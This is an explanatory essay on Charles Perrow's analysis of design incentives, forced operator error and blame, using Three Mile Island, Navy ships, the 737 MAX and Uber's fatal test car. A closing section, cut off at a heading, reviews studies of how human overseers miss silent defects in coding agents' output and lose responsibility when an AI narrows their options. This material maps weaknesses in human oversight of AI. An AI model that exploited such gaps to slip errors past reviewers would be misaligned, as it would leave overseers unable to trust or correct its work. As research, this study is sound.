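# Charles Perrow on the organizational context of human factors engineering, and human oversight of AI

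## What did Perrow say keeps human factors engineers from shaping design?

Human factors engineering is the practice of designing equipment to suit the physical and mental capacities of the people who use it. Europeans usually call it ergonomics. The field dates from the Second World War. Psychologists spent much of the war selecting pilots who could cope with a demanding cockpit, and late in the war they began selecting the cockpit that best suited pilots. Accidents fell and more people could qualify to fly, according to the National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983). The profession then grew slowly, with membership of the Human Factors Society rising from 90 at its founding in 1957 to 1,956 twenty years later.

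In *Organizational Context of Human Factors* (1982), the American sociologist Charles Perrow asked why human factors engineers had so little influence on equipment design. He blamed mainly top management, which he said seldom rewards design engineers for thinking about the people who operate the equipment. His argument also bears on the newer practice of AI oversight, in which organizations assign people to check or stop an AI system's actions with tools those people did not design.

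Perrow (1925–2019) spent his career studying large organizations and worked at Yale from 1981. His best-known book, *Normal Accidents* (1984), argues that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and leave little slack. His interest in accidents also led him to human factors. According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2010), he wrote a background paper in 1979 for the presidential commission on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, and in 1981 he joined the National Research Council's Committee on Human Factors. Research offices of the Navy, Air Force and Army had set up the committee to work out what basic research the field needed. Most of its members were psychologists and engineers. Its first report, in 1983, listed "organizational context in relation to design" among the topics still in progress.

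Perrow studied that topic with a grant from the Office of Naval Research, which received his fifty-page report in November 1982. In 1983 he published an article, "The Organizational Context of Human Factors Engineering", in *Administrative Science Quarterly*, a journal on organizations.

### The model

The 1982 report starts with a simple account in which a human factors engineer advises a design engineer, who then designs the equipment. Human factors engineers mostly have a background in engineering psychology, so they study how far a single person at a machine can reach, how quickly he or she responds, and how much work is too much. Perrow had collected enough "horror stories" of bad control panels to conclude that these traditional concerns "are more urgent, and have more payoff" than the organizational ones he was about to raise. But the simple account doesn't explain why designers so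 often ignore human factors engineers' advice.

Perrow added what he called the social structure of the organization, meaning its goals, rewards, lines of authority and shared beliefs. Social structure determines what earns design engineers credit and how much they learn about the results of their work. It affects human factors engineers through their numbers, budget and standing, which limit how much they can influence design engineers. It affects operators through supervision, production pressure and their chances of a better job.

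Design engineers then produce the equipment, which changes the operators and the social structure around them. For example, a designer who puts one plant's controls at stations on separate decks makes it hard for the crew to talk to each other. Human factors engineers can unintentionally have a similar effect. Perrow suggested that if they treat the operator as a set of physiological limits, the organization will tend to manage operators that way too, with specific orders, a single line of command and training from the manual.

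Perrow said his essay's main point was that technical criteria do not fully determine a design. Designers usually fail to notice that they have choices, and each choice encourages some ways of organizing work over others.

Perrow described most of what he said about design engineers as "conjecture", and knew of no systematic evidence on it "or even good case studies". He said his claims about how equipment shapes organizations rested on "speculations" that urgently needed research. His model is a set of hypotheses illustrated with examples, some from published studies and some from conversations at Boeing and in the Navy.

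### Who pays for a bad design

Perrow thought an organizational analyst should give little weight to explanations that blame the design engineers. Such an analyst expects managers and professionals to respond to the rewards, penalties and beliefs that come from the top. If top managers wanted equipment that suited operators, they could tell designers that the knowledge exists, require them to use it, and reward them for doing so. Perrow suspected that some faults would take comparatively little effort to avoid, such as giving two identical, adjacent subsystems different panel layouts or putting a key safety device where almost nobody can reach it. A lack of knowledge is probably not why faults like these persist.

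Leaving aside mass-market goods such as cameras and televisions, Perrow argued that operators bear the consequences of poor design, since they have to make the system work every day. The design engineer will probably never learn how the design turned out. Top management hears little about the problem, and perhaps only after awarding the next contract. Operators can complain, but everyone else considers their complaints self-serving.

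Better information would have only a limited effect, because Perrow thought top managers could know about design problems and still regard the costs as minor when their own rewards depended on other things. By 1982 the defects of nuclear control rooms and the maintenance problems of high-performance military aircraft were already common knowledge. Naval officers rotated every two or three years, even in design and procurement, and systems took years to arrive after they were specified, so the officer who approved a specification might well have moved on before the first crew tried the result. Buyers also wanted the latest designs, which were generally untested, and speed, power and maneuverability sold better than a promise of easy maintenance.

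One of his examples comes from the journalist James Fallows. The Air Force had a design for a relatively cheap fighter that was easy to fly and maintain. Its bureaucracy rewarded people for writing sophisticated specifications, and they turned the design into a much more expensive aircraft. Ground crews were held responsible when aircraft could not fly, but nobody was for the cost overruns. The story supports Perrow's point about who bears the consequences of design decisions. It fits less well with his emphasis on top management, because the Air Force Chief of Staff opposed the changes and could not stop them. At least in a large bureaucracy, the person nominally in charge may not control the rewards that influence designers.

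Design engineers who never meet the consequences of their work come to judge it by their own standards. Perrow contrasted this design logic with an operating logic, the standards of someone who has to run and maintain the thing:

| Design logic favors | Operating logic favors |
|---|---|
| compact equipment | easy access to controls and information |
| new designs and the latest equipment | proven designs, familiar equipment and easy maintenance |
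| off-the-shelf gauges and controls | legible controls that differ according to their function |
| information about each subsystem | information about the whole system |

Designers' interests can conflict with operators' interests without anybody meaning harm. An engineer who designs one subsystem can easily display its state without consulting anyone. To display the state of the whole system, the engineer has to coordinate with the people who designed the other subsystems. The operator, who has to understand the whole system when something goes wrong, would want that display but has no part in the decision. Perrow wrote of the designers' "innocent self-interests", which professional training and company rewards both reinforce. He also borrowed the economists' term "externality" for harm that falls on people outside the decision, which here includes fatigue, boredom, frustration and, above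 all, accidents.

### Why human factors engineers carry little weight

Human factors engineers are supposed to bring the operating logic into the design office, but they can usually only advise, and Perrow thought their position made the advice easy to ignore. There were few of them, probably well under 10,000 in the United States. A small group within a firm has little influence unless top management thinks its work is critical or it occupies a key point in the flow of information. It also has fewer contacts elsewhere in the organization, and so fewer chances to learn of a change in policy or find an ally.

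A group's influence also depends on the kind of resources it has. Perrow drew on research on organizational power to argue that people come to discount a group's fixed budget and staff. Resources that top management can move around at its discretion, such as supplemental funds and temporary personnel, often bring more influence even when they are smaller. Human factors engineers had access to neither kind of resource, while design engineers had access to both.

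Human factors engineers also rely largely on examples or common sense, while the people they must persuade trust numbers. Perrow cites a 1967 study by David Meister and Donald Farr, which found that others saw human factors engineers as soft and qualitative, and design engineers as hard and quantitative. Human factors engineers also argue about what operators will do, where a design engineer would talk about efficiency or the share of time a system is running. Colleagues therefore see them as the operators' advocates, which hurts their standing in an organization where people already blame most failures on operator error. Design engineers, meanwhile, appear to have top management as their constituency.

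Staff at Boeing told Perrow a story about how much proof a design engineer could demand. Human factors engineers had worked on the flight deck of the 767 jetliner from the beginning of its development, but a navigation radio receiver still reached nearly final form with knobs that were very hard to turn. When a human factors engineer pointed this out, the designers rejected the argument. They also rejected the engineer's judgment, after trying the other knobs in the cockpit, that those were easier. The engineer then ran a test showing that only the stronger half of men and the strongest quarter of women could turn the knob, and the designers rejected that too. Finally, the engineer spent considerable time measuring the force needed to turn the control knobs on the earlier 747, 737 and 727, and gave a formal presentation showing that the new knobs were significantly harder to turn. The designers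 then agreed that there was a problem, but Boeing had already ordered the equipment. People there informally put the size of the problem at about half a million dollars.

Perrow took the case of the Boeing knob as an example of designers accepting quantitative data after ignoring qualitative evidence that was just as plain. That doesn't quite fit, because the strength test had already produced numbers and persuaded no one. The designers were persuaded by a comparison with knobs that Boeing had already put into service, so perhaps they needed a standard they already accepted more than they needed a measurement. Either way, the adviser carried the whole burden of proof over a knob, at a company whose human factors work Perrow admired.

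### The Navy's steam plant

Perrow's example of outright neglect was a new steam propulsion plant that the Navy had installed in about 100 vessels, including carriers, frigates and destroyers, during its most recent burst of building. The plant doubled the steam pressure from about 600 to 1,200 pounds per square inch. Human factors engineers, Perrow wrote, were "nowhere in sight" during its design. He counted 37 serious boiler explosions in five years, with no deaths and a few serious injuries, citing an April 1981 Navy newsletter.

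Perrow called the plant a "monstrosity" and took many of his details about it from a 1982 Navy study. Six people ran the plant, which extended through four decks and had hundreds of gauges and even more valves. Between them, they had to master 67 sets of operating procedures. Lighting the boiler, the most critical step, took delicate coordination between stations on different decks, but the crew wore ear protection against the noise and communicated largely by loudspeaker, with one operator acting as messenger. Some valves had the wrong labels, and others sat behind hot pipes or under a heavy deck plate that someone had to lift. The diagrams did not match the equipment. On one aircraft carrier, the entire boiler crew turned over within 15 months, and new members learned by following the old ones around.

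An article from the early 1970s by the U.S. Naval Institute, an independent association for naval professionals, helps explain why the Navy built the plant. Smaller and lighter steam plants left room for more weapons and electronics without a much bigger ship. This is design logic at the scale of a fleet, since the ship's designers gained space while the boiler crews got a plant that an official in charge of improving it described as "more demanding and less forgiving". The article also reports fatal boiler explosions on two ships, the *Dewey* and the *Goldsborough*, so the plants could be dangerous even though there were no deaths in Perrow's five years.

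The same article reports that the office of the Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's senior officer, was worried about the condition of these plants as early as October 1964. Other priorities took precedence over the repair programs, and the main improvement program began only in 1971. Perrow claims both that managers may know of a problem but give it low priority and that word of problems reaches them late. The first claim fits this case better, since the Navy's leadership heard about the trouble fairly early.

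The second complication is that the ships had other problems besides bad design. In April 1973 the Navy had only 84.4 percent of its authorized boiler technicians, and the war in Vietnam had cut into maintenance and training. When examiners in the Atlantic Fleet inspected 25 ships with these plants, they found 21 unsatisfactory. We can't tell from the 37 explosions alone how many a better layout would have prevented. But the shortage of skilled people was partly a design problem, because the Navy chose a plant that demanded more skill and then staffed it with about as many people as a Second World War destroyer had.

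After bad publicity and a harsh report from an independent panel, an admiral agreed to "recommend" that vendors and naval designers consider using one of the Navy's human factors groups on the next fleet, probably the last new design of the century. The group was delighted, but its position was still weak. When Perrow asked, it said it could assign only eight specialists to the program, which was worth several billion dollars.

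### Where managers pay attention

Boeing, by contrast, had a sizable team on the 767 and 757, and kept part of it on to handle later modifications. Perrow attributed the difference to who can make trouble for top management. The DC-10 had a badly designed cargo door that people could force shut, so that it looked safely closed when it wasn't. When the door blew open as the cabin pressurized, the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, suffered for it. Airlines can buy other aircraft, passengers can choose other airlines, independent investigators publish what they find, and injured people sue. The space program faced pressure too, because the public watched it on television. Organizations with captive members or customers, such as the military, face much less pressure.

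Such exposure did not always produce good design. On one moon voyage, ground controllers gave potentially disastrous wrong readings three times because three clocks with identical features stood close together. Perrow claimed only that the open organizations were far more concerned with human factors, "as far as I can determine". He had also looked for neglect, and said he did not suppose all organizations were like the ones he described.

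Perrow's own exceptions suggest that customers and lawsuits are only part of the explanation. The Air Force had human factors engineers working alongside the designers of cockpit displays, and he considered the Navy's work on carrier landings exemplary, even though both services have captive members. But in both cases the operator was a pilot, and Perrow observed elsewhere in the report that operators with high status have a significant say in design. Airline pilots also had a union with the money to investigate accidents itself. The enlisted sailors in the boiler rooms had low pay, little formal training and no such union.

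## How does design shape the operator's work, and why is the operator blamed?

Besides placing the gauges, designers decide who can talk to whom, which skills people practice and how much of the whole system anyone understands. Perrow gave the example of an automated warehouse that the Navy was installing in some of its depots. Each operator would spend a whole shift alone on a lifting platform, following a computer's commands among bins 17 feet high or more, unable to see or talk to the others. Such systems have frequent faults and rarely work the way the manual describes, so operators need to share what they have learned. In the warehouse, they could not do so or find out which colleagues they could rely on.

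Perrow expected that a person who watches a machine do the work would lose the skills needed in a crisis, pay less attention, trust the equipment too much and hesitate to step in. The job is mostly tedious, but when something fails, the operator suddenly has too much to do and doesn't understand the system well. Perrow admitted that organizational theory had no sensible way to organize a job like this.

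Engineers who see people as the weak part of a system automate what they can and leave someone to watch the rest. Perrow wrote, "For the want of a robot, stands an operator." The operator copes by resisting the equipment or working around it, and managers take this behavior as evidence that they were right to leave so little to human judgment.

Perrow found an alternative in Michael Gaffney's 1982 work on merchant shipping. Better navigation and collision-avoidance aids had not reduced accidents. The American industry responded with more automation, so ships' officers spent more time monitoring equipment. The European industry began to design equipment for a whole bridge crew and trained junior officers to question doubtful decisions. The example shows that designers had a choice, but Perrow gave no accident figures to show which approach was safer.

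### Why monitoring is hard, and why the job persists

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, presented a conference paper on the same problem in September 1982, two months before Perrow's report. The published version, *Ironies of Automation* (1983), describes designers who consider the operator unreliable and try to eliminate the job. They automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, which usually means watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

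People are bad at monitoring automated systems. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person can't keep paying effective visual attention to something that hardly changes. An alarm can do the monitoring instead, but someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge called monitoring a computer's decisions "an impossible task", because the computer may decide faster, and on more factors, than a person can check. And if a company installed it because human judgment wasn't good enough, the monitor has little basis for overruling it.

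Taking over is also hard because manual skills fade without use. An experienced operator can move an industrial process to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner overshoots in both directions. An expert who has only been monitoring may perform like a beginner, and has to take over just when the process is behaving strangely. Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what it was doing, but an emergency leaves no time for that. Bainbridge also suspected that the automated plants of the day relied on the skills of people who had once run them manually, which later generations would not have. The most reliable automation might therefore need the most spending on training.

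Bainbridge explains why the monitoring job is hard for anyone, even in a company that cares about its operators. According to Perrow, organizations keep creating such jobs because the people who choose the design get credit for other things and never have to do the monitoring. If he is right, publishing Bainbridge's findings would not change much by itself. Better incentives for designers would not be enough either if Bainbridge is right, because some monitoring jobs would remain impossible. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend the idea of an "irony", which they use to mean a solution that makes its problem worse, to human factors engineering itself, which relies mainly on training, procedures, design and automation.

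### Do managers want less skilled operators?

A less innocent explanation comes from Karl Marx, who argued that capitalists reduced workers' skills in order to control them, whether or not production became more efficient. Perrow cited two historical studies, by Harry Braverman and Daniel Clawson, that developed this view, along with David Noble's study of the machine tool industry. He called Noble's work the most striking modern demonstration that managers "will sacrifice efficiency for labor control".

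Perrow cited this claim with approval but did not show that it applied to boiler rooms or nuclear plants. He raised it because almost nobody else had studied how equipment shapes organizations, and he admitted that his own account was speculative. That account doesn't require the motive, because in it, designers are mostly unaware of their choices or adopt top management's preferences without thinking about them. Managers who never noticed the problem might respond to better information, but managers who wanted a less skilled workforce already have one. Perrow left both possibilities open when he wrote that most organizations neglect human flexibility, "if not deliberately defeat" it.

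### How an accident becomes operator error

Perrow described two ways people arrive at a finding of "operator error". The first treats it as a residual category. Investigators find that no equipment failed and conclude that the operator must have, which overlooks equipment that misleads people while working as designed. The second is political. People presume that a sophisticated design is better and less likely to fail than a simple one, so they blame the operator when it does fail.

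He preferred to call many of these mistakes "forced errors". In tennis, a forced error is a shot a player misses because the opponent made it difficult. Deceptive displays, overload and hard-to-reach controls can force an operator's error in the same way.

Blaming the operator is an odd practical choice, since human behavior is harder to change than machinery. But Perrow thought it spared people a worse conclusion, that if engineers cannot make some dangerous systems safe, nobody should build them.

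Operators who expect blame protect themselves. Perrow argued that an operator may follow the written rules to create a legal record, even when she knows that they don't fit the situation. Experienced refinery operators each had their own way of running the plant and had to disguise it. Both habits make the records a poor guide to how people really work. In an earlier article, *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), Perrow also pointed out that nobody notices when operators break a procedure and nothing goes wrong, so investigators see only the violations that came before accidents.

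Commercial pilots, with their high status and well-funded union, could resist blame better than the Navy's boiler crews. Perrow cites the Air New Zealand DC-10 that hit Mount Erebus in Antarctica as a successful challenge. The official inquiry faulted the pilots, but a royal commission later faulted the airline. High status doesn't always protect pilots from blame, though. According to the writer Tom Wolfe, test pilots who heard of a crash blamed the pilot, because they had to believe that they could get themselves out of any danger.

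### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to reduce pressure in the reactor's cooling system and then stuck open. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the operators relied on a light that showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close. Emergency cooling started automatically, but the operators cut its flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100 because water was rising in the pressurizer, a tank that regulates pressure, and they had learned not to let it fill. If they had left the emergency cooling alone, the reactor core would not have been damaged.

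The control room made the situation hard to understand. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, with no way to pick out the important ones, and some key indicators were on the back of the control panel. The printer that logged alarms fell more than an hour and a half behind. No instrument directly showed that the cooling water was turning to steam. A shift supervisor told the commission that even in normal operation, there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit.

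The best evidence that the error was forced comes from another plant. In September 1977, operators at Davis-Besse in Ohio, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor, interfered with the emergency cooling after a relief valve stuck open. The plant was running at only 9 percent power, and there were no serious consequences. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer urged the company to send operators clear instructions, but it still hadn't sent any when the Three Mile Island accident happened 13 months later. Individual carelessness is a poor explanation if two crews make the same mistake with similar equipment. Perrow added that some of the manufacturer's experts had also worried about filling the pressurizer.

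Babcock & Wilcox blamed the operators. The commission agreed that their actions had turned an incident into a serious accident, but said that "operator error" did not explain the fundamental causes. It held the utility, its suppliers and the federal regulator responsible for poor training, confusing procedures, the failure to learn from earlier incidents and the design of the control room. Perrow thought the report still blamed the operators most. His criticism seems too harsh, though the report did call the operators' actions the "major factor".

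The commission also concluded that a few fairly inexpensive improvements to the control room could have helped significantly. This supports Perrow's suspicion that some design faults are cheap to avoid. It fits less well with his 1981 article, which called the accident unpreventable because such systems are too complex for anyone to anticipate every failure. Part of the article's evidence was that the new instructions operators received after the accident proved dangerous at another plant within months and had to be changed again. Better displays could probably have made this accident less severe without ruling out others.

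### The USS John S. McCain

On August 21, 2017, the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten of the destroyer's sailors died. The captain had seen the helmsman struggling to manage steering and speed at once, so he ordered a second sailor to take over the speed from a neighboring station. During the change, someone accidentally transferred the steering there too. The helmsman found that the wheel did nothing and reported a loss of steering. The controls for the two propellers had also become unlinked, so when the second sailor tried to slow the ship, only the left propeller slowed. The ship turned left into the tanker's path.

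The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found nothing wrong with the steering system. An investigator who used operator error as a residual category could have stopped there and blamed the crew. But the board also found that the design of the touch-screen controls made the crew's errors more likely, according to its findings as reprinted in the boating magazine PassageMaker. The written procedures did not explain how to transfer control between stations, and the crew was poorly trained and badly short of sleep. The NTSB's summary, *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*, gives the probable cause as the Navy's lack of effective oversight.

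Miller, Rose and colleagues at ProPublica reported that each station showed the sailors who had the steering in a small box of green text, slightly larger than ordinary print. The system had issued 63 alerts that month, mostly about steering. The captain had stopped trusting it and ran it in a backup mode for more direct control. In the normal mode both stations had to confirm a transfer of steering, but in backup mode one station could take it alone. This is close to the cycle Perrow described. An unreliable system led the captain to work around it, the workaround removed a safeguard, and the Navy blamed the crew for what followed.

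The Navy had bought the system partly because it let as few as three sailors stand watch on the bridge. Its own review after the collision criticized designers for adding automation to save money without considering the effect on operators.

The Navy at first charged the captain with homicide. It later dropped that charge, and he entered a guilty plea for dereliction of duty instead. So did the chief petty officer whose job was to teach the crew to use the system, though he had received at most an hour of instruction on it himself. The helmsman lost pay and rank. The Navy also removed five commanders senior to the captain, including four admirals. But Miller and colleagues found no known consequences for anyone who had developed the system or decided to install it. The Navy later told its destroyer captains to divide control of steering and speed between two sailors whenever they used the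 system, the same arrangement the *McCain*'s captain had ordered.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Perrow had used Boeing to show how outside pressure makes a company attend to human factors. The two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people and are a difficult case for his argument.

Both aircraft had a new automatic function called MCAS, which lowered the nose when a sensor indicated that it was too high relative to the oncoming air. On each flight the sensor gave a false reading. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), MCAS pushed the Indonesian aircraft's nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots raised it again each time until the last few. The Ethiopian crew seem to have turned off the electric controls that MCAS acted through, as the emergency procedure required. But they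 still had to pull hard to keep the aircraft level, and the flight data suggest that they turned the controls back on shortly before the final dive.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognize an unwanted MCAS movement and respond correctly right away. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator, allowed manufacturers to make such assumptions. Boeing tested pilots in a simulator by moving the nose down, but did not simulate the sensor failure that could cause this. The pilots in the test therefore didn't face the other effects of a bad sensor, such as a shaking control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude. The pilots in the crashes had to deal with all of these effects at once, but Boeing had examined just one subsystem.

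The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure held Boeing and the FAA responsible in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), citing faulty engineering assumptions, a lack of openness by Boeing's management and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. They also reported that pilots did not know about MCAS and that Boeing had rejected an indicator light for it. The NTSB did not judge the pilots because, its chairman said, that was a matter for the Indonesian and Ethiopian investigations.

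The outside pressures that Perrow relied on did not produce a cockpit that suited the pilots, and some may have worked against one. According to the committee's staff, limiting pilot training was one of the MAX's design objectives. Airlines had reason to want an aircraft that their existing 737 pilots could fly without expensive simulator sessions, so their interests could differ from their pilots'. Outside scrutiny did make it harder to leave the blame with the crews, but only after two crashes. Perrow's comparison between open and closed organizations seems to explain who gets blamed better than who gets a good design.

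In 1982 Perrow listed the NTSB among the bodies that seemed to prefer a finding of operator error. That claim now seems out of date, because in both of these cases the board looked closely at the design and at the organizations responsible.

### Errors that design did not force

Operators also make mistakes that no design forced on them. At Three Mile Island, someone closed two valves for a routine test and left them closed. Perrow called this the most blatant operator error of the accident, though apparently not an important cause. The captain of the *McCain* did not bring in extra crew for the crowded approach to Singapore. The Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* records that this went against Navy policy and that three of his officers had raised it with him. He sensibly wanted the crew to get more sleep, but he was still responsible for the decision.

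One way to judge whether an error was forced is to look at how other people did with the same equipment. The Davis-Besse incident suggests that the error at Three Mile Island was largely forced. The other two cases are less clear. On the Indonesian aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had the same sensor fault, switched off the electric controls and landed safely. Other destroyers had used the *McCain*'s control system for years without a major accident. The designs of the MAX and the destroyer's bridge therefore made errors more likely but not inevitable, so it is better to treat "forced" as a matter of degree.

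A second objection is that blaming the organization can excuse individuals who should have done better. The *McCain*'s chief petty officer, for example, admitted that he had cleared sailors for duty without proper training. Perrow's reasoning could excuse almost anyone, because designers respond to rewards their managers set, and the managers respond to rewards of their own. Perrow stops at top management because it has the most power to change the rewards. That is a reason to look there for a remedy, but it doesn't settle who deserves blame. The Three Mile Island commission's report criticized both the operators' actions and the organizations behind them.

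Other researchers have questioned how much depends on the equipment. From the mid-1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, studied what they called high-reliability organizations, which run hazardous operations with very few serious accidents. On aircraft carriers they found young crews with high turnover launching and landing jets safely. They attributed this safety to constant training, overlapping checks and letting the person closest to a problem decide, whatever their rank.

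This work seriously challenges Perrow's view that accidents are inevitable in some systems. It is less of a challenge to his 1982 report, which recommended equipment that would encourage much the same habits by giving operators more discretion, more contact with each other and several ways to detect an error. He also considered the Navy's human factors work on carrier landings exemplary, so equipment may have contributed to the crews' good record. Because the Berkeley group chose organizations that already had good records, we can't use their studies to estimate how often organizations run badly designed equipment safely.

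## Is a person overseeing an AI system in the same position?

The main roles in Perrow's model have rough counterparts in AI. The developer of an AI system decides what it displays and when it requests approval, much as a design engineer decides where to put the gauges. The organization that deploys the system resembles Perrow's top management, since it chooses the product, sets the number of overseers and decides what earns them credit. The overseer is in the operator's position and has to catch the system's mistakes with the tools the others provide. But if an organization buys its AI system from another company, its managers can't directly reward the developers for thinking about overseers and can only press for it as customers.

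This comparison is an inference from Perrow's 1982 report. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, cites his 1984 book *Normal Accidents* but not his 1983 article. *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on human oversight by Faas, Uth and colleagues, cites Elish but not Perrow. Neither uses his argument about how managers reward designers.

### The moral crumple zone

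A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish uses "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had limited control over it. The blame protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator", whether or not anyone intended this. Unlike Perrow's forced error, which concerns the cause of a mistake, the term describes who is held responsible afterward.

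Elish uses Three Mile Island as an example of a moral crumple zone. She expects these mostly after highly publicized accidents, when journalists can settle on a culprit early. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the mid-1980s. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose. By then, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer's software, so the technicians did not take the blame.

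### The Uber test car

On the night of March 18, 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo SUV running Uber's own driving software, with a safety driver at the wheel.

According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". Each time the label changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had not designed the software to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk.

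The software identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber was worried about false alarms, so it had made the software wait one second before braking hard. The safety driver was supposed to act during that second, but the car gave her no warning. After that second, the software could not avoid the crash within the braking limit Uber had set, and Uber had programmed it not to brake hard if that would only lessen the impact. The car sounded an alert and began to slow gently with 0.2 seconds left. It hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

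The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever its software was driving. The two companies said that Volvo's radar and Uber's might interfere with each other and that the brakes could not prioritize between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but it suggests that the safeguard Uber gave up in favor of relying on the safety driver was a useful one.

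Uber told its safety drivers to watch both the road and the software, hold their hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency. They also had to record unusual events on a tablet, and they were banned from using their phones. Their three-week training included motorized dummies that simulated jaywalking pedestrians, a hazard that Uber had not prepared its software for.

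Until the fall of 2017, a second Uber employee sat in the passenger seat to record events. Uber then combined the two jobs, which let it run more test cars. Fortune (2019) reported that Cruise, General Motors' self-driving affiliate, used two people per car. A colleague in the next seat would probably have made it harder for a driver to watch television, even though Uber's second employee was not there mainly to watch the road.

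This driver's phone streamed a television show for the whole trip. She looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, including five of the last six seconds before the impact. A camera in the car recorded her, but supervisors rarely reviewed the footage, and usually only after someone reported a problem. Even so, Uber had caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule in less than a year and fired half of them. A few months before the crash, it had given this driver a performance award for professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

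The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause, and estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding in time. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers, and failure to deal with automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that rarely fails, as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. In the *McCain* collision, by contrast, the board had named the Navy's lack of oversight as the probable cause.

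Elish recounts that soon after the crash, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver could be charged. Prosecutors announced in 2019 that they had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted the driver for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

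The case only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone. The driver had a working brake pedal and would have had time to use it, and streaming a show was her own choice. But her distraction was foreseeable, and Uber had removed several safeguards that might have compensated for it. Arizona suspended Uber's permission to test, but only the driver faced criminal punishment. When Uber resumed testing nine months later, it had removed the one-second delay and found a way to keep Volvo's braking on. This supports Perrow's suspicion that organizations can often fix such faults once they have a reason to.

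### What overseers miss

People remain the main check on many AI agents, systems that carry out a series of steps on their own. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 74 percent of which relied mainly on human evaluation. It also cites an experiment showing how such evaluation can fail.

In that experiment, reported in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in a third of the tasks. In another third it had an error that made the automatic checks fail, and in the rest it had a "silent defect", an error that the checks didn't catch. Participants could read, run and edit the code or question the agent, and could move on once the checks passed and they were satisfied. The researchers had told them that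 the checks covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 percent. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 solutions they got wrong. In 65 of the 71 cases they did more than the required check, but in 23 of those the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to look over its own work. One program, for instance, was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. The obvious test was to enter a charge and an equal refund and see whether the balance came to zero. In five cases, participants produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognize it.

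The participants took a passed check to mean more than it did, much as the operators at Three Mile Island did with the light for the relief valve. Professionals seem to take similar shortcuts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports that software developers oversee coding agents through improvised and changing practices. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reports from the same study that experienced developers often assumed code was correct if it passed its tests.

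Longer tasks make it harder to find the relevant information. Wang and colleagues used an AI model to analyze the full records of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. Errors typically occurred about a fifth of the way through a run, and visible symptoms appeared much later. In 72 percent of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. The study did not test human overseers, but it suggests that they would need help finding the few relevant lines as well as access to the complete record.

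### When the overseer has only one option

Faas and colleagues examined the overseer's authority. Their 274 participants watched videos of ten simulated drone flights and had up to seven seconds to respond to a critical situation in each. The screen showed six possible actions, but for some participants an AI system had blocked all but four, two or one of them. They could also reject every option. In the first nine flights, the AI left the right action available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, and participants then rated how responsible they were for the crash.

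Participants with one option felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, who did not differ significantly from each other. The paper gives no effect size, but its test statistic (H = 98.87) implies that the number of options accounted for about 36 percent of the variance in participants' ranked answers, a large effect. Participants with one option did not hold the system's developer any more responsible than the others did.

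They also made better decisions, because the AI had removed the wrong answers. Leaving two or four options didn't improve decisions compared with leaving six, so in this experiment the restrictions helped only when they left the overseer with no real choice. Participants could still refuse, but did so in fewer than 2 percent of decisions. An organization that sets up oversight this way can name someone as responsible who doesn't feel responsible and has little reason to. However, the participants were inexperienced people watching a simulation, and they rated their responsibility after a crash they couldn't have prevented.

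### Do agents make their overseers worse?

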